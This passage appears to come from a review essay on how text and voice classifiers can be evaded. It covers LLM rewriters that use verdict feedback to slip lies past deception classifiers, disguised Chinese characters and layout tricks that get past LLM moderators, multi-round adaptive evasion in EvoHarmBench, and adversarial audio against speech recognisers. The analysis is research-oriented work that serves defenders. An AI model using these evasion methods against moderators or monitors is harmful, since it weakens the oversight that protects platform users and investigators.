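Kleinberg and colleagues checked the second experiment's rewrites in two ways. Software compared numerical representations of the meaning of each rewrite and its original, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.91 for rewrites aimed at readers and 0.95 for those aimed at the classifier. The researchers also asked 244 people whether each story followed realistically from the summary it was based on. On a five-point scale, the original lies averaged 3.89 and the two sets of rewrites 3.83 and 3.85, differences small enough to be due to chance.

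The human check is weaker than it looks because nobody compared a rewrite with the original lie. In one published example, the summary says the writer's mother nearly died while getting a pacemaker and then recovered. The original lie says that people make mistakes and that the surgery went wrong. The rewrite aimed at readers says that even skilled professionals have setbacks and that there were complications. Both versions fit the summary, but only the original suggests that somebody was at fault, which would matter in a complaint against the hospital.

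The researchers did not report these checks for the first experiment, where one version of the task called for new material. In an example about a holiday in Italy, GPT-4-turbo added a moonlit lake and a drawer full of faded brochures. The rewrite preserves the meaning if all that matters is that the couple rented a cabin and went hiking, but a person who signs the statement also has to vouch for the added details.

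### Letting the rewriter see the score

Kleinberg and colleagues aimed their rewrites at the bag-of-words model because they could see which words it relied on and because it had best resisted the first set of rewrites. They never aimed any at the stronger, fine-tuned model. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) attacked a similar classifier, a fine-tuned ModernBERT that was also 78% accurate on Hippocorpus stories. Kleinberg and Verschuere were among the authors, so this is a follow-up by the same group, not an independent replication.

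The language model Llama 3.3 and 330 people recruited online rewrote stories that had been shortened to about 500 characters. They tried to make the classifier label lies as true and true stories as lies, while keeping the meaning and staying within 20 words of the original length. After each attempt they received the classifier's verdict and confidence, but no information about which cues it used. They could make up to ten attempts, stopping once the verdict changed.

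As a control, Llama also paraphrased the same stories once without mention of lying or a classifier. The table shows how often each approach reversed the verdict.

| Rewriter | Lies that passed as true | True stories flagged as lies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| Llama, trying to change the verdict, first attempt | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama, up to ten attempts | 90.6% | 4.2% |
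| People, up to ten attempts | 52.7% | 52.2% |

Repeated feedback added almost 37 percentage points to Llama's success with lies. In the 2025 experiment, the researchers had to supply a list of the classifier's most important words. A liar outside the laboratory could get that list only from a leak, a published description or a copy of the model. Pfründer and colleagues show that a score and a few attempts can replace that list. Llama needed an average of 2.4 attempts to reach its largest change on a lie, compared with 4.2 for people.

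The plain paraphrases complicate the idea of target alignment, because more than a third of the lies passed without any attempt to disguise them. The more likely explanation is that this classifier tends to read Llama's prose as truthful. Selection could also have played a part, since Pfründer and colleagues used only stories that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80% confidence, and extreme scores tend to become less extreme after any change. But that should have affected the true stories too, and their scores moved by less than one percentage point on average. The general rewrites in the 2025 experiment, which were meant for people, also got more lies past the fine-tuned model. Information about the judge still helps more lies pass, but a fine-tuned classifier can miss lies after ordinary rewriting alone, which did not happen with the bag-of-words model.

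The 90.6% success rate is probably somewhat too high. Pfründer and colleagues tried three language models and reported the most effective one. They also excluded 52 of Llama's 330 sequences because at least one attempt was too short, and a sequence with many failed attempts had more chances to include a short one. Another model was given 191 lies. If Llama was given about as many, counting every excluded lie as a failure would lower its success rate to roughly 76%.

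The paper compares an AUC of 0.77 after Llama's rewrites with 0.86 before any attack, which understates the drop. The 0.86 comes from the full test set, but the classifier had made no errors on the stories chosen for the attack, so its AUC there started at 1. Llama's failure to make true stories look false also kept the AUC after the attack higher. Because Llama stopped rewriting a lie as soon as the classifier accepted it as true, many rewritten lies still scored as less truthful than the true stories. The operator could catch some of them with a stricter threshold, until attackers responded by rewriting further after the first success.

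People were worse than Llama at keeping the meaning. Independent raters scored how realistically each version followed from the summary, and people's rewrites averaged 3.15 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the originals and 3.66 for Llama's rewrites. The researchers dropped the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites before calculating success rates. In the rest, people used cues largely in line with deception theory, with fewer words about thinking when they wanted a story to look true and more when they wanted it to look false. Llama used fewer of these words in both cases, which helped make lies look true but was almost no help in making stories look false.

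### If honest people use language models too

The plain paraphrases roughly show what happens when people use a language model only to tidy their writing. Paraphrasing would rarely get honest writers flagged by ModernBERT, which flagged only 0.8% of their paraphrased stories. The classifier wrongly flagged 27% of the true stories in its full test set, and paraphrasing might clear some of them, but the experiment left those stories out.

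Liars would benefit more. If the 35.4% figure held in practice, the monitor would miss over a third of the lies it had detected with high confidence before the rewrite, including those of people who didn't know about the monitor and used the language model only to improve their grammar.

An operator might respond by looking for signs of rewriting. Pfründer and colleagues trained two simple classifiers to tell originals from rewrites using 30 measures of language, such as sentence complexity and the share of nouns. On 114 test texts, they recognised Llama's rewrites with 99–100% accuracy, compared with 70–77% for people's rewrites. Llama's rewrites were not designed to hide its style, which made them easier to detect.

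Treating signs of rewriting as signs of lying would be a mistake. It would have worked very well in the 2025 experiments, but only because the researchers had rewritten every lie and none of the true stories. If everyone used language models, it would flag an honest applicant who wanted help with written English as readily as a fraudster.

The effect on human readers is unknown, because no experiment here asked them to judge detail after a language model had rewritten both the lies and the true stories. An honest person can add real details if the model prompts for them. If the model invents details instead, it puts false claims into a true statement, and an investigator who checks them may conclude that the whole account is a lie.

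### From typed stories to real statements

The writers of these stories did not have to answer questions about them. Someone making an insurance claim online or chatting with a victim can take a minute to run each message through a language model, which a suspect in an interview room cannot do. A suspect who memorises a rewritten story must keep its extra details consistent when the interviewer asks about them. Kleinberg and colleagues expect methods based on checkable facts to hold up better, but their experiments did not test this.

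The lies were also invented from start to finish to match somebody else's summary. Loconte and colleagues found that 64% of the reports in their review studied fabrication, although most everyday lies mix true and false material. A person who tells a true story but changes one fact already has most of the real detail that these rewrites were meant to imitate.

ModernBERT worked well only on the kind of story it was trained on. When Pfründer and colleagues tested it on four other collections, including hotel reviews and trial testimony, it was right only 51–59% of the time, so rewriting such material could do little to lower its accuracy further.

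## Why do text classifiers miss meanings that people still understand?

People could barely tell the invented stories in those experiments from the true ones, so when a classifier missed a rewritten lie, readers often missed it too. By contrast, readers can usually understand insults, adverts and negative film reviews, but a classifier may miss their meaning because it relies on particular words, breaks unusual spellings into fragments, cannot see or hear the text as people do, or lacks context that the audience has.

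### Relying on particular words

A classifier trained on film reviews may learn that "boring" is strong evidence of a negative review, but learn little about a synonym that appears only a few times. A fine-tuned language model has already been trained on general text that includes the synonym, but that doesn't always help.

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2021) gives an example using RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It labelled the phrase "first good then bothersome" negative with 74.5% confidence. An automated attack replaced "bothersome" with "galling", and the label changed to positive with 88.7% confidence. Most readers would find the new phrase at least as negative. When the researchers' software replaced the rare word with a more common one, the classifier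 labelled the phrase negative again.

### Breaking up unusual spellings

A language model usually processes text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, rather than letter by letter. A program called a tokeniser first divides the text into these tokens. A common word such as "cancel" is often a single token, and the model has learned a lot about it. If someone types "cnacel" by mistake, the tokeniser might produce "cn", "ace" and "l". None of these has much to do with ending a contract, and "ace" has an unrelated meaning. A person recognises the word from its letters and the rest of the sentence.

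Many misspellings don't change a classifier's result, either because they are common enough for the model to have learned them or because the rest of the message still shows what it is. Hummel and colleagues tried mild edits on spam messages, such as replacing letters with digits. In one of their examples, "network" and "customer" are misspelled, but the message still opens with "WINNER!!" and offers a claim code.

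### What readers see and hear

Readers know that "gr8" sounds like "great" and that two v's look like a w. Software stores each character as a number, and these numbers contain no information about which letters look alike across alphabets. A text model can learn these connections only if its training data contain enough examples of people using them.

Chinese gives writers more ways to disguise text visually because many characters have recognisable parts. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 加 ("add"), which a writer can split into 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"). A reader sees the two halves of a familiar character, but the software receives two different characters with their own meanings. Two annotators looked at 572 altered characters without surrounding text and identified the originals 99.13% of the time. The researchers had kept only alterations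 they found recognisable, so the figure does not apply to disguised writing in general.

Layout also carries meaning. On a poster, readers can tell which words belong together by their shared size, colour or position. A moderation system that receives only a sequence of tokens loses much of that information. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) exploited this by placing harmful phrases inside harmless text. It tested thirteen moderation systems, including commercial services, with at most three queries to the system per message. People recognised the harmful content in more than 86% of cases, while the systems detected less than 1%.

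Yang and colleagues had first run a user study to find the layouts in which people most easily recognised the harmful content. Someone scrolling quickly through a feed might notice less than the participants did. Even so, the result suggests a problem that a more capable language model cannot solve by itself, because the information is missing from its input.

### Context and shared knowledge

"Well done" is praise after somebody passes an exam and sarcasm after somebody drops a tray of glasses. A classifier that scores one message at a time gives both the same score. The operator can supply earlier messages as context, but that doesn't help if the event happened offline and nobody mentioned it in those messages.

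Some meanings are understood only by members of a group. If pupils call a strict teacher "the weather", then "the weather is awful today" is an insult to them and a remark about rain to everyone else. A classifier would miss the insult, and so would a human moderator from outside the school. A test of whether people still understand such messages therefore needs judges from the intended audience. People in monitored communities develop coded vocabulary, as a later section describes.

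### Early attacks on letters and words

The first attacks on neural text classifiers changed individual letters and words. Hummel and colleagues trace this work to HotFlip, a method published in 2018. HotFlip chooses which characters or words to replace by using the model's gradients, which show how the model's error responds to small changes in the input. Calculating the gradients requires white-box access, but later attacks needed only the model's outputs. They found the words that most affected the classification and replaced them with words of similar meaning.

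Kleinberg and colleagues describe a well-known 2021 result from Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, in which RoBERTa classified 94.9% of film reviews correctly before an attack and 40.8% after it. The attack queried the model to learn how it weighed the words, then substituted less common synonyms, such as "tremendous" for "wonderful". This reversed about 57% of the classifications that had been correct. Accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing because the attack searched for changes that would cause errors.

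However, automatically chosen synonyms often change the meaning. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults answered a questionnaire that included labelling texts as positive or negative. They labelled 88.78% of the original texts correctly, but only 71.86% of texts altered by nine word-based attacks. For two of the attacks, their accuracy was between 50% and 60%, close to guessing. Many of the early attacks that fooled classifiers had therefore also changed what the text meant to people.

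### People against algorithms

Automated attacks might damage a text's meaning because software is bad at choosing synonyms. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could do better. They asked 43 online workers to change the output of a RoBERTa classifier that was 93.8% accurate on film reviews. The workers could replace individual words but not add or remove any. They saw the classifier's output after every change, and the interface highlighted the words that influenced it most.

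The workers first practised without having to preserve the meaning, and reversed the classification of 86% of reviews. When they had to keep the sentiment and grammar intact, this fell to 48.8% of 170 reviews. Academic researchers with experience in language processing did worse. Mozes and colleagues then ran four published attack algorithms on the same reviews and asked other people to rate the sentiment of the altered versions.

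| Who or what replaced the words | Verdicts reversed | Share of these in which readers still saw the original sentiment | Average queries per valid evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

Multiplying the two percentages suggests that people succeeded while preserving the sentiment about 28% of the time, compared with 92% for TextFooler. These figures are approximate because the researchers left out texts whose average rating was exactly neutral. People needed far fewer queries, although the count excludes those the interface used to highlight influential words.

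People may have done worse than the algorithms because they changed the words that readers rely on. Pfründer and colleagues point out that people know which words convey sentiment, but have less insight into which ones convey deception. In a film review, people therefore change words such as "dullest", which both readers and the classifier take as signs of a negative review. The workers' successful changes moved readers' ratings by an average of 1.15 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.28 to 0.47 for the algorithms. An algorithm that tries hundreds of replacements can find words that affect the classifier much more than they affect readers.

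Unchanged overall sentiment is still weak evidence that the meaning survived. One reviewer recommended a film to anybody who had trouble sleeping and called it one of the dullest they had ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and the classifier then labeled the review positive. Readers rated the sentiment of the altered review 1.0 on average, the most negative score possible, because the jokes about falling asleep were still there. The review was still negative overall, but one sentence now meant the opposite of what the reviewer had written.

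The word-for-word rule also makes the task artificial. When the workers could write their own reviews, they fooled the classifier 80% of the time. Mozes and colleagues suggest that replacing whole phrases might preserve meaning more reliably, and language models have since made such rewriting easy.

### Can large language models read disguised text?

Large language models are trained on far more text than these classifiers, which might help them recognise disguised words. Wang and colleagues tested twelve of them as moderators of Chinese messages, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each test paired an original message with a version containing visually altered characters. The alterations followed fixed rules, so the results show how well disguise works without feedback from the models' decisions.

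Across 176,916 pairs, recall for harmful messages fell by 6.1 percentage points, accuracy across four labels fell by 5.0 points, and the false alarm rate rose by 4.7 points. These effects are modest compared with the 54-point drop in the film-review experiment, but the languages, tasks and types of change differ, and the older attack chose its changes by querying the model.

When the messages were disguised, the models got 24.3% of their previously correct decisions wrong, but accuracy fell by only five points because some wrong decisions became right. In a smaller, more carefully balanced set of messages, the models were right on about 65% of the originals. If that rate held throughout, the new errors would have lowered accuracy by about 16 points, so corrected decisions must have raised it by about 11. Only some of the changes therefore favoured the person trying to evade the models.

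The effect also depended on which words were changed. Wang and colleagues marked the words that were most important to the correct label, such as an insult or its target. Altering only those words made the models misclassify 22.7% of the messages they had previously classified correctly. The figure was 18.4% when only the rest of the message was altered, and 31.7% when both were. Unusual text therefore seems to disrupt classification even when the most important words are intact.

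Simple remedies helped little. In the balanced set, a prompt that warned the models about disguised characters raised the share of correct decisions that stayed correct after the disguise from 83.6% to 84.6% for characters split into parts, and from 76.2% to 77.6% for lookalikes from other scripts. Showing the message as an image, which only ten of the twelve models could accept, helped with the lookalikes but made split characters harder.

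Wang and colleagues also asked each model to transcribe the message, state its intended meaning and then label it. Depending on how strictly the researchers compared the answers, the models first went wrong when transcribing 17–34% of messages and when working out the intended meaning of 10–15%. For another 27–39%, the models recovered the meaning but gave the wrong label. The disguise probably did not cause all of these labeling errors, since the models also mislabeled about a third of the undisguised messages in the balanced set.

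Some of the labels are also debatable. Two annotators agreed only moderately better than chance before the researchers resolved the disagreements (κ = 0.333, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). People could read nearly every altered character but often disagreed about whether a message was harmful.

### Twelve rounds of feedback

Evaders on a real platform can change a blocked message and post it again. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how much evaders could achieve by adapting in this way. The researchers, based at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, collected 5,002 messages that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The messages contained advertising that drew customers elsewhere, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, or spam. The researchers sorted them into 229 clusters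 of similar messages.

Thirteen models served as moderators. Seven were leading large language models, and the other six were versions of three small models, each tested with and without extra training for moderation. A separate language model rewrote the messages and revised its approach over twelve rounds in response to the moderator's decisions. An attempt succeeded only if the moderator passed the message and another model judged that its harmful meaning was still recognisable.

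Jian and colleagues also sent the original messages to the seven leading models. This baseline is important because the originals had already evaded at least one moderation system.

| Moderator | Originals missed | Evasion success after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
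| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

As the first column shows, the leading models caught on average about 62% of messages that had evaded the platforms' own systems. However, the researchers specified which type of violation to look for, which a platform would not know in advance. They also instructed the models to let a message through when the evidence was insufficient, which would have made the models miss more.

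The average success rate rose by 42 points over twelve rounds, with most of the improvement in the early rounds before it levelled off. To limit this kind of learning, a platform would therefore have to allow evaders very few attempts. Abuse was the hardest type of message to get past the leading models, with an average success rate of 62.5%, compared with 91.7% for pornography.

Jian and colleagues attribute the 42-point rise to adaptation, but they compared no rewriting with rewriting that used feedback, so a single rewrite might have produced some of the rise. Their transfer test gives a rough idea of how much depended on feedback from the particular moderator. They sent rewrites developed against one of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to the other two unchanged, and between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded. Measured against the success rates in the table, these rewrites kept roughly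 40–50% of the gain over the original messages. The rest of the gain apparently depended on developing the rewrites against the same moderator that judged them.

The experiment also gave better feedback than most users get. The moderator returned a written reason for each decision, which the rewriting model could use in the next round. Somebody posting on a platform may see only that a message has disappeared. However, each approach had to work for a cluster of up to 25 messages, and an evader who tailored each message might do better.

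Success also depended heavily on which model did the rewriting. The main experiment used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, partly because it was less likely to refuse, and it succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.0% of the time. When Qwen3-32B rewrote the texts and judged their meaning, the rate was 39.9%, barely above the 37.1% of originals that Gemini missed. The rate fell to 12.3% with GPT-5.5 in both roles, mainly because it refused, produced acceptable text or returned warnings for 79% of requests.

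### Did the disguised messages still make sense?

The model that rated meaning was given the original message alongside the rewrite, which makes a disguise much easier to understand. Ratings ran from 1 to 5, and a 3 was enough to count as success. For messages containing contact details, a 3 meant that a reader could recover the details only with considerable reasoning. Some of the successful rewrites might therefore confuse their intended readers.

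Human annotators checked 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. They agreed that the harmful meaning had survived in 84% of those the model had accepted and 77% of those it had rejected. Because the model rejected so many readable messages, Jian and colleagues describe their success rates as a conservative lower bound.

The published average of 80.3% for the leading models could be too high as well as too low. If only 84% of the counted successes were genuine, it would fall to about 67%. Readable messages that the judge wrongly rejected would raise it again only if they had also passed moderation, and even if all of them had, it would reach only about 83%. These estimates assume that the error rates in the sample hold for the leading models. Both are well above the 38.4% baseline.

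The small models did worse, with an average evasion success rate of 91.2%. Three of them had received extra training on 5,000 real messages from a moderation platform, half of them harmful. This training lowered the evasion success rate against Qwen3-4B from 92.2% to 89.1%, but the rate rose from 91.2% to 91.4% against Qwen3-8B and from 90.6% to 92.5% against DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Examples of past violations did little to prepare the models for messages that changed in response to their decisions. A later section covers adversarial training, which uses evasive examples instead.

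Both benchmarks use Chinese text, in which writers can disguise a word by changing parts of its characters as well as by using its sound. English offers fewer ways to alter the parts of a character, so the figures may not apply to English. The messages in *EvoHarmBench* are also unusual even for Chinese platforms, because the researchers chose messages that had escaped moderation. Moderators would probably catch more of the ordinary abuse and spam at the first attempt.

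Operators could catch more disguised messages by making their moderators stricter or by flagging unusual writing. *EvoHarmBench* contains no harmless messages, so it cannot be used to estimate how many innocent users this would affect. Wang and colleagues advise against treating odd characters as evidence of harm, because people also write in dialect, mix scripts and play with typography for innocent reasons. In their tests, the false alarm rate rose even without such a rule.

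## Can a speaker fool a classifier that listens to the voice?

A monitor on a phone call receives sound, so odd spellings and lookalike characters don't help a speaker evade it. It may transcribe the call and score the text, as the phone company's filter does, or score the voice itself. A speaker can try to fool either kind by talking differently, adding a calculated disturbance to the audio, or using software to produce the voice.

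| Method | What changes | What the speaker needs | Can someone simply talking use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling the voice | Pitch, loudness, pace, pauses and expressed emotion | Self-control and some idea of the cues | Yes |
| Adding a disturbance | The audio signal, though the speech sounds much the same to a listener | Software, a way to insert or play the disturbance, and usually a copy of the model or a similar one | No |
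| Converting or synthesising the voice | The whole sound of the voice | Voice software and a way to feed its output into the call | No |

Researchers have measured attacks on the audio signal in detail. The two large studies of lying and the voice described below, from Columbia University and an Oklahoma jail, show how well software detects lies, but the speakers weren't asked to try to beat it. The software still missed many lies.

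### What acoustic classifiers measure

Most acoustic classifiers start by measuring a few properties of the voice. Pitch depends on how fast the vocal cords vibrate, and intensity corresponds to loudness. Jitter is small variation in frequency from one vibration to the next, and shimmer is small variation in strength. Other measures capture hoarseness, speaking rate and the balance between low and high frequencies. The software usually summarises each measure over an utterance, for example as an average or a maximum.

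Classifiers for emotion, stress and deception can all use these measures, but they learn from different examples. Levitan (2019), in *Deception in Spoken Dialogue*, points out that listeners can label the emotion in a recording, whereas only the speaker can say which statements were lies. A classifier trained on listeners' labels learns what anger sounds like to other people, which may differ from what the speaker feels. A furious customer who speaks gently has evaded the monitor only if the company wants to find callers who are angry rather than callers who sound angry.

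Truth tellers get nervous too, as Vrij described, so a classifier that measured stress perfectly could still accuse honest people of lying.

### The Columbia corpus

Levitan's doctoral thesis uses 122 hours of speech from 340 people, recorded at Columbia University. Pairs of strangers sat in a soundproof booth with a curtain between them and took turns interviewing each other. Each interviewee had to answer 24 questions about their life, such as what their mother did for a living, and lie in half of the answers. They gained a dollar for every lie the interviewer believed and lost a dollar for every one the interviewer caught.

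Levitan trained classifiers on different kinds of cues and tested them on speakers not in the training data. The table shows their accuracy on complete answers, including replies to follow-up questions. Guessing would give 50%.

| Basis for the decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sound of the voice | 58.1% |
| Words | 65.0% |
| Grammar, including words tagged by part of speech | 69.3% |
| Words and grammar | 69.8% |
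| Words, grammar and sound | 69.4% |
| Human interviewers' judgement | 56.8% |

The best result, almost 70%, came from a classifier that used only transcripts, and adding the sound of the voice did not improve it. That classifier received no information about pitch or loudness, so a speaker would have to change their words to evade it. The classifier that used only sound was barely more accurate than the human interviewers.

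On average, people's maximum pitch and loudness were higher when they lied. The test results imply a Cohen's d of about 0.15 for pitch and 0.2 for loudness, far below a medium effect. Speaking rate and average pitch did not differ reliably. Some speakers lowered their pitch when lying. Levitan cites a 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, which found higher pitch in lies but no reliable change in loudness.

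The classifiers needed long answers to work well. When they scored single stretches of speech between pauses, accuracy fell to 52.9% using sound alone and 56.3% using all the cues together. A monitor that tried to flag lies as a caller spoke would do little better than guessing, at least with these methods.

Even the results for complete answers probably overstate how well the method works. Levitan reported the best of several classifiers for each set of cues, and recorded the speech with head-mounted microphones in a quiet booth. The software also compared each answer with the same speaker's other answers, which a monitor cannot do at the start of a speaker's first call.

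Accuracy varied between speakers, but much of that variation was probably chance. Scores for individual speakers, which combine recall with the share of flags that are correct on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 31 to 92, with a standard deviation of 11 points. With at most 24 answers per person, the standard deviation would be about 9 points even if the classifier were equally good on everybody. The results therefore give little reason to think that some people are naturally better at fooling the classifier.

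### Voice stress analysis in a jail

Police forces have bought a different kind of software, called voice stress analysis. Its developers built on 1971 research into tiny muscle tremors, and claim that the stress of lying changes similar tremors in the vocal cords. Levitan calls the method pseudoscience, partly because researchers have not confirmed that these tremors exist in the voice.

*Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues, 2007) tested two of the best-known products. The Computer Voice Stress Analyzer, or CVSA, draws a chart of each answer for a trained examiner to read. A pointed peak supposedly indicates truth, and a flattened one a lie. By 2006 its manufacturer claimed more than 1,400 police customers. Layered Voice Analysis, or LVA, is also supposed to identify the cause of the stress, and reports readings for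 anxiety, uncertainty and sexual arousal. Its manufacturer had not released the method for scientific review.

The researchers took the manufacturers' training courses, then asked 319 people who had just been arrested in Oklahoma County about their recent use of five drugs. A urine test after each interview showed who had lied. This is a much better test than most laboratory experiments, because the arrestees chose for themselves whether to lie and were already in trouble with the police.

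Averaged over the five drugs, the programs caught 15% of lies and passed 91.5% of true answers. They classified 84.7% of answers correctly, but only because most answers were true. In the pooled CVSA results, the researchers caught 16 of 81 lies and flagged 78 of 763 true answers, so they were right 83% of the time. They would have been right 90% of the time if they had called every answer true. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the study, puts the accuracy at about 50%, no better than flipping a coin. Averaging the programs' rates for lies and true answers gives a similar figure, 53%.

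An expert's readings of the CVSA charts did not show the weak signal that seemed to appear in the researchers' readings. The researchers flagged 20% of the lies and 10% of the true answers, while the expert, who had trained CVSA examiners, flagged 19% of the lies and 27% of the true answers. The expert gave no verdict on about half of the charts because of distortion. For the two programs combined, only the answers about PCP showed a statistically significant difference between lies and truths, and that result was based on nine liars.

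Discover's *More Bad News For Voice "Lie Detection"* describes Horvath and colleagues' 2013 study of police questioning, which added to the doubts about LVA. It also mentions a British local authority's plan to use LVA to catch liars over the phone.

Expecting voice analysis may nevertheless have made people more honest. Among the 215 arrestees whose urine showed recent drug use, 14% denied having used any drug. In a similar survey in 2003 that did not use voice analysis, 40% of 122 such arrestees denied it. Both groups knew a urine test would follow, so the urine test alone cannot explain the difference.

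Damphousse and colleagues attribute the difference to the "bogus pipeline" effect, in which people answer more honestly because they believe a machine can expose them. This is plausible, but the study did not randomly assign arrestees to the two surveys, which took place more than two years apart and in different surroundings. The earlier survey was also longer. The difference varied by drug, too. Between the earlier survey and the later one, the share of users who lied about their use fell from 33% to 11% for marijuana, but only from 52% to 46% for cocaine.

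If the effect is real, it depends on people believing in a test that does not work, so somebody who has read the jail study has less reason to confess. Damphousse and colleagues also warn that a suspect who trusts the software may falsely confess, believing they must have forgotten the crime.

### Can people control their own cues?

The Columbia interviewees earned money when the interviewer believed them, so they had a reason to control their voices. Their pitch and loudness still rose slightly. This hints that people do not remove these cues by instinct, but nobody had told the interviewees which cues mattered, and they were trying to fool a person rather than a classifier.

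Someone who did know the cues would have to change the right thing. Levitan's software adjusted each measurement for the speaker's own habits:

z = (x − μ) / σ

In the formula z = (x − μ)/σ, x is the measurement for one answer, and μ and σ are the speaker's average and standard deviation. Suppose a speaker's highest pitch averages 200 hertz with a standard deviation of 20, and reaches 220 in a lie. The lie scores z = 1. If the speaker talks 30 hertz higher throughout, the average rises to 230 and the lie to 250, so z is still 1. Putting on a higher or lower voice for the whole interview would not change the score. The speaker would have to alter the difference between their lies and their true answers, which means monitoring their pitch while inventing a story.

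A speaker trying to fool a classifier could easily change their pauses in the wrong way. The Columbia interviewees said "um" and similar fillers more often when lying, but Levitan cites a 2006 study in which pauses were more common in truthful speech. Removing every "um" might therefore help against a classifier trained on the Columbia recordings but backfire against one trained on recordings from the 2006 study.

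A liar also gains little by controlling their voice. Perfect control would reduce the accuracy of Levitan's sound-only classifier from 58% to about 50%, and the jail software already missed 85% of lies. Liars therefore have more reason to work on their story than on their voice.

Emotion classifiers may be easier to influence. If a classifier was trained on listeners' labels, it should often label a performance the same way as the listeners it convinces, and many people put on a calm or cheerful voice at work. The Columbia and jail studies did not test this prediction. In a proper test, researchers would tell some speakers what the classifier measures, let them try again after seeing their scores, and check whether human listeners heard the same change. The next section covers research on how company executives deliberately control their vocal tone outside the laboratory.

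### How a small disturbance changes the output

Attacks on the audio signal work differently, because the speaker's delivery can stay the same. A recording is a long list of numbers, typically 16,000 for every second of speech that a recogniser processes. If x is the recording and δ is a small disturbance, the change in a model's score is roughly

score(x + δ) − score(x) ≈ Σ gᵢδᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient, which shows how much the score would change if the i-th number rose slightly. Random noise pushes the score up at some points and down at others, so most of its effect cancels out. An attacker who knows the gradients can choose the sign of every δᵢ so that all the pushes go the same way. Three seconds of audio contain 48,000 numbers. If they all had equal influence, the calculated disturbance would move the score about √48,000, or 220, times as far as typical random noise of the same size.

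Real models do not respond in such a simple way, so the attacker's software repeats the calculation many times in small steps. Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, used this method to make DeepSpeech, an older speech recogniser, produce transcripts they had chosen. Their software looked for the δ that would

minimise ‖δ‖² + c × loss(x + δ, chosen transcript).

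The first term keeps the disturbance quiet, the second measures how far the recogniser is from producing the chosen transcript, and c sets the balance between them. The researchers had full access to the model and worked with digital recordings of 109 speakers.

A caller who uses this attack to change the transcript might fail a separate check on whose voice it is. After attacks with short target phrases such as "open the door", two speaker recognition models still matched every speaker to their original recording. With one 19-word target, one model matched only 44% of speakers and the other 72%. The longest phrases also needed louder disturbances, so length alone may not explain the drop.

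### Attacking speech as it happens

Dar and colleagues started with finished recordings. During a live call, the attacker must produce the disturbance before the words it is meant to disrupt. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that listened to the first second or more of a sentence, transcribed it, used a language model to predict the next words and generated three seconds of disturbance. The system aimed to cause as many transcription errors as possible rather than to produce a particular transcript.

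They measured the damage as the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

The main target was wav2vec 2.0, a widely used speech recogniser, and the recordings were of people reading audiobooks. The speech carried 100 times as much energy as the disturbance, so a listener could probably follow it easily but might hear some noise. These results are for attacks that began with one second of listening.

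| Condition | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| No attack | 2% |
| White noise of equal energy | about 2% |
| Attack with no processing delay | 35.6% |
| Attack after a half-second delay | 16.3% |
| Attack after a one-second delay | 18.9% |
| Undelayed attack, tested on HuBERT, a similar recogniser | 19.1% |

The 35.6% error rate can't yet be achieved in a live call, because it applies only if the system generates the disturbance instantly. Xie and colleagues report that this took 0.6 seconds on average. With delays of half a second or a second, the highest error rate in any of their tests was 21.2%, still about ten times the rate without an attack.

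A disturbance may also have almost no effect if the attacker does not know which recogniser the monitor uses. Xie and colleagues trained their system using wav2vec 2.0's gradients. Disturbances made for that model partly transferred to HuBERT but barely affected Whisper-small, whose error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4%. Whisper uses the surrounding words when it transcribes, which may let it recover from local damage to the audio.

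Predicting the words clearly helped the attack in most tests, but the benefit is harder to explain than the paper's title suggests. Replacing the prediction with the recogniser's own transcript of the next three seconds usually weakened the attack, so the benefit apparently did not come from accurate prediction.

An attacker could also target the software that removes background noise before speech reaches a person or a recogniser. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, made four denoising models output gibberish by adding noise that listeners generally could not hear. Audio and multimedia experts who tried to transcribe the output of three of the models confirmed that it was unintelligible.

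Each of those attacks needed the model's gradients, the exact recording and about an hour on a powerful graphics processor. Simple attempts to transfer an attack to another model failed, as did attempts to make a single inaudible disturbance that worked on any sentence. Even a caller who knows what they will say cannot reproduce the exact waveform by speaking, so they would have to play a recording. If the person at the other end also hears the cleaned-up audio, the attack destroys the message for them as well as for the monitor, so it is not evasion in the sense used here.

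### Loudspeakers, rooms and phone lines

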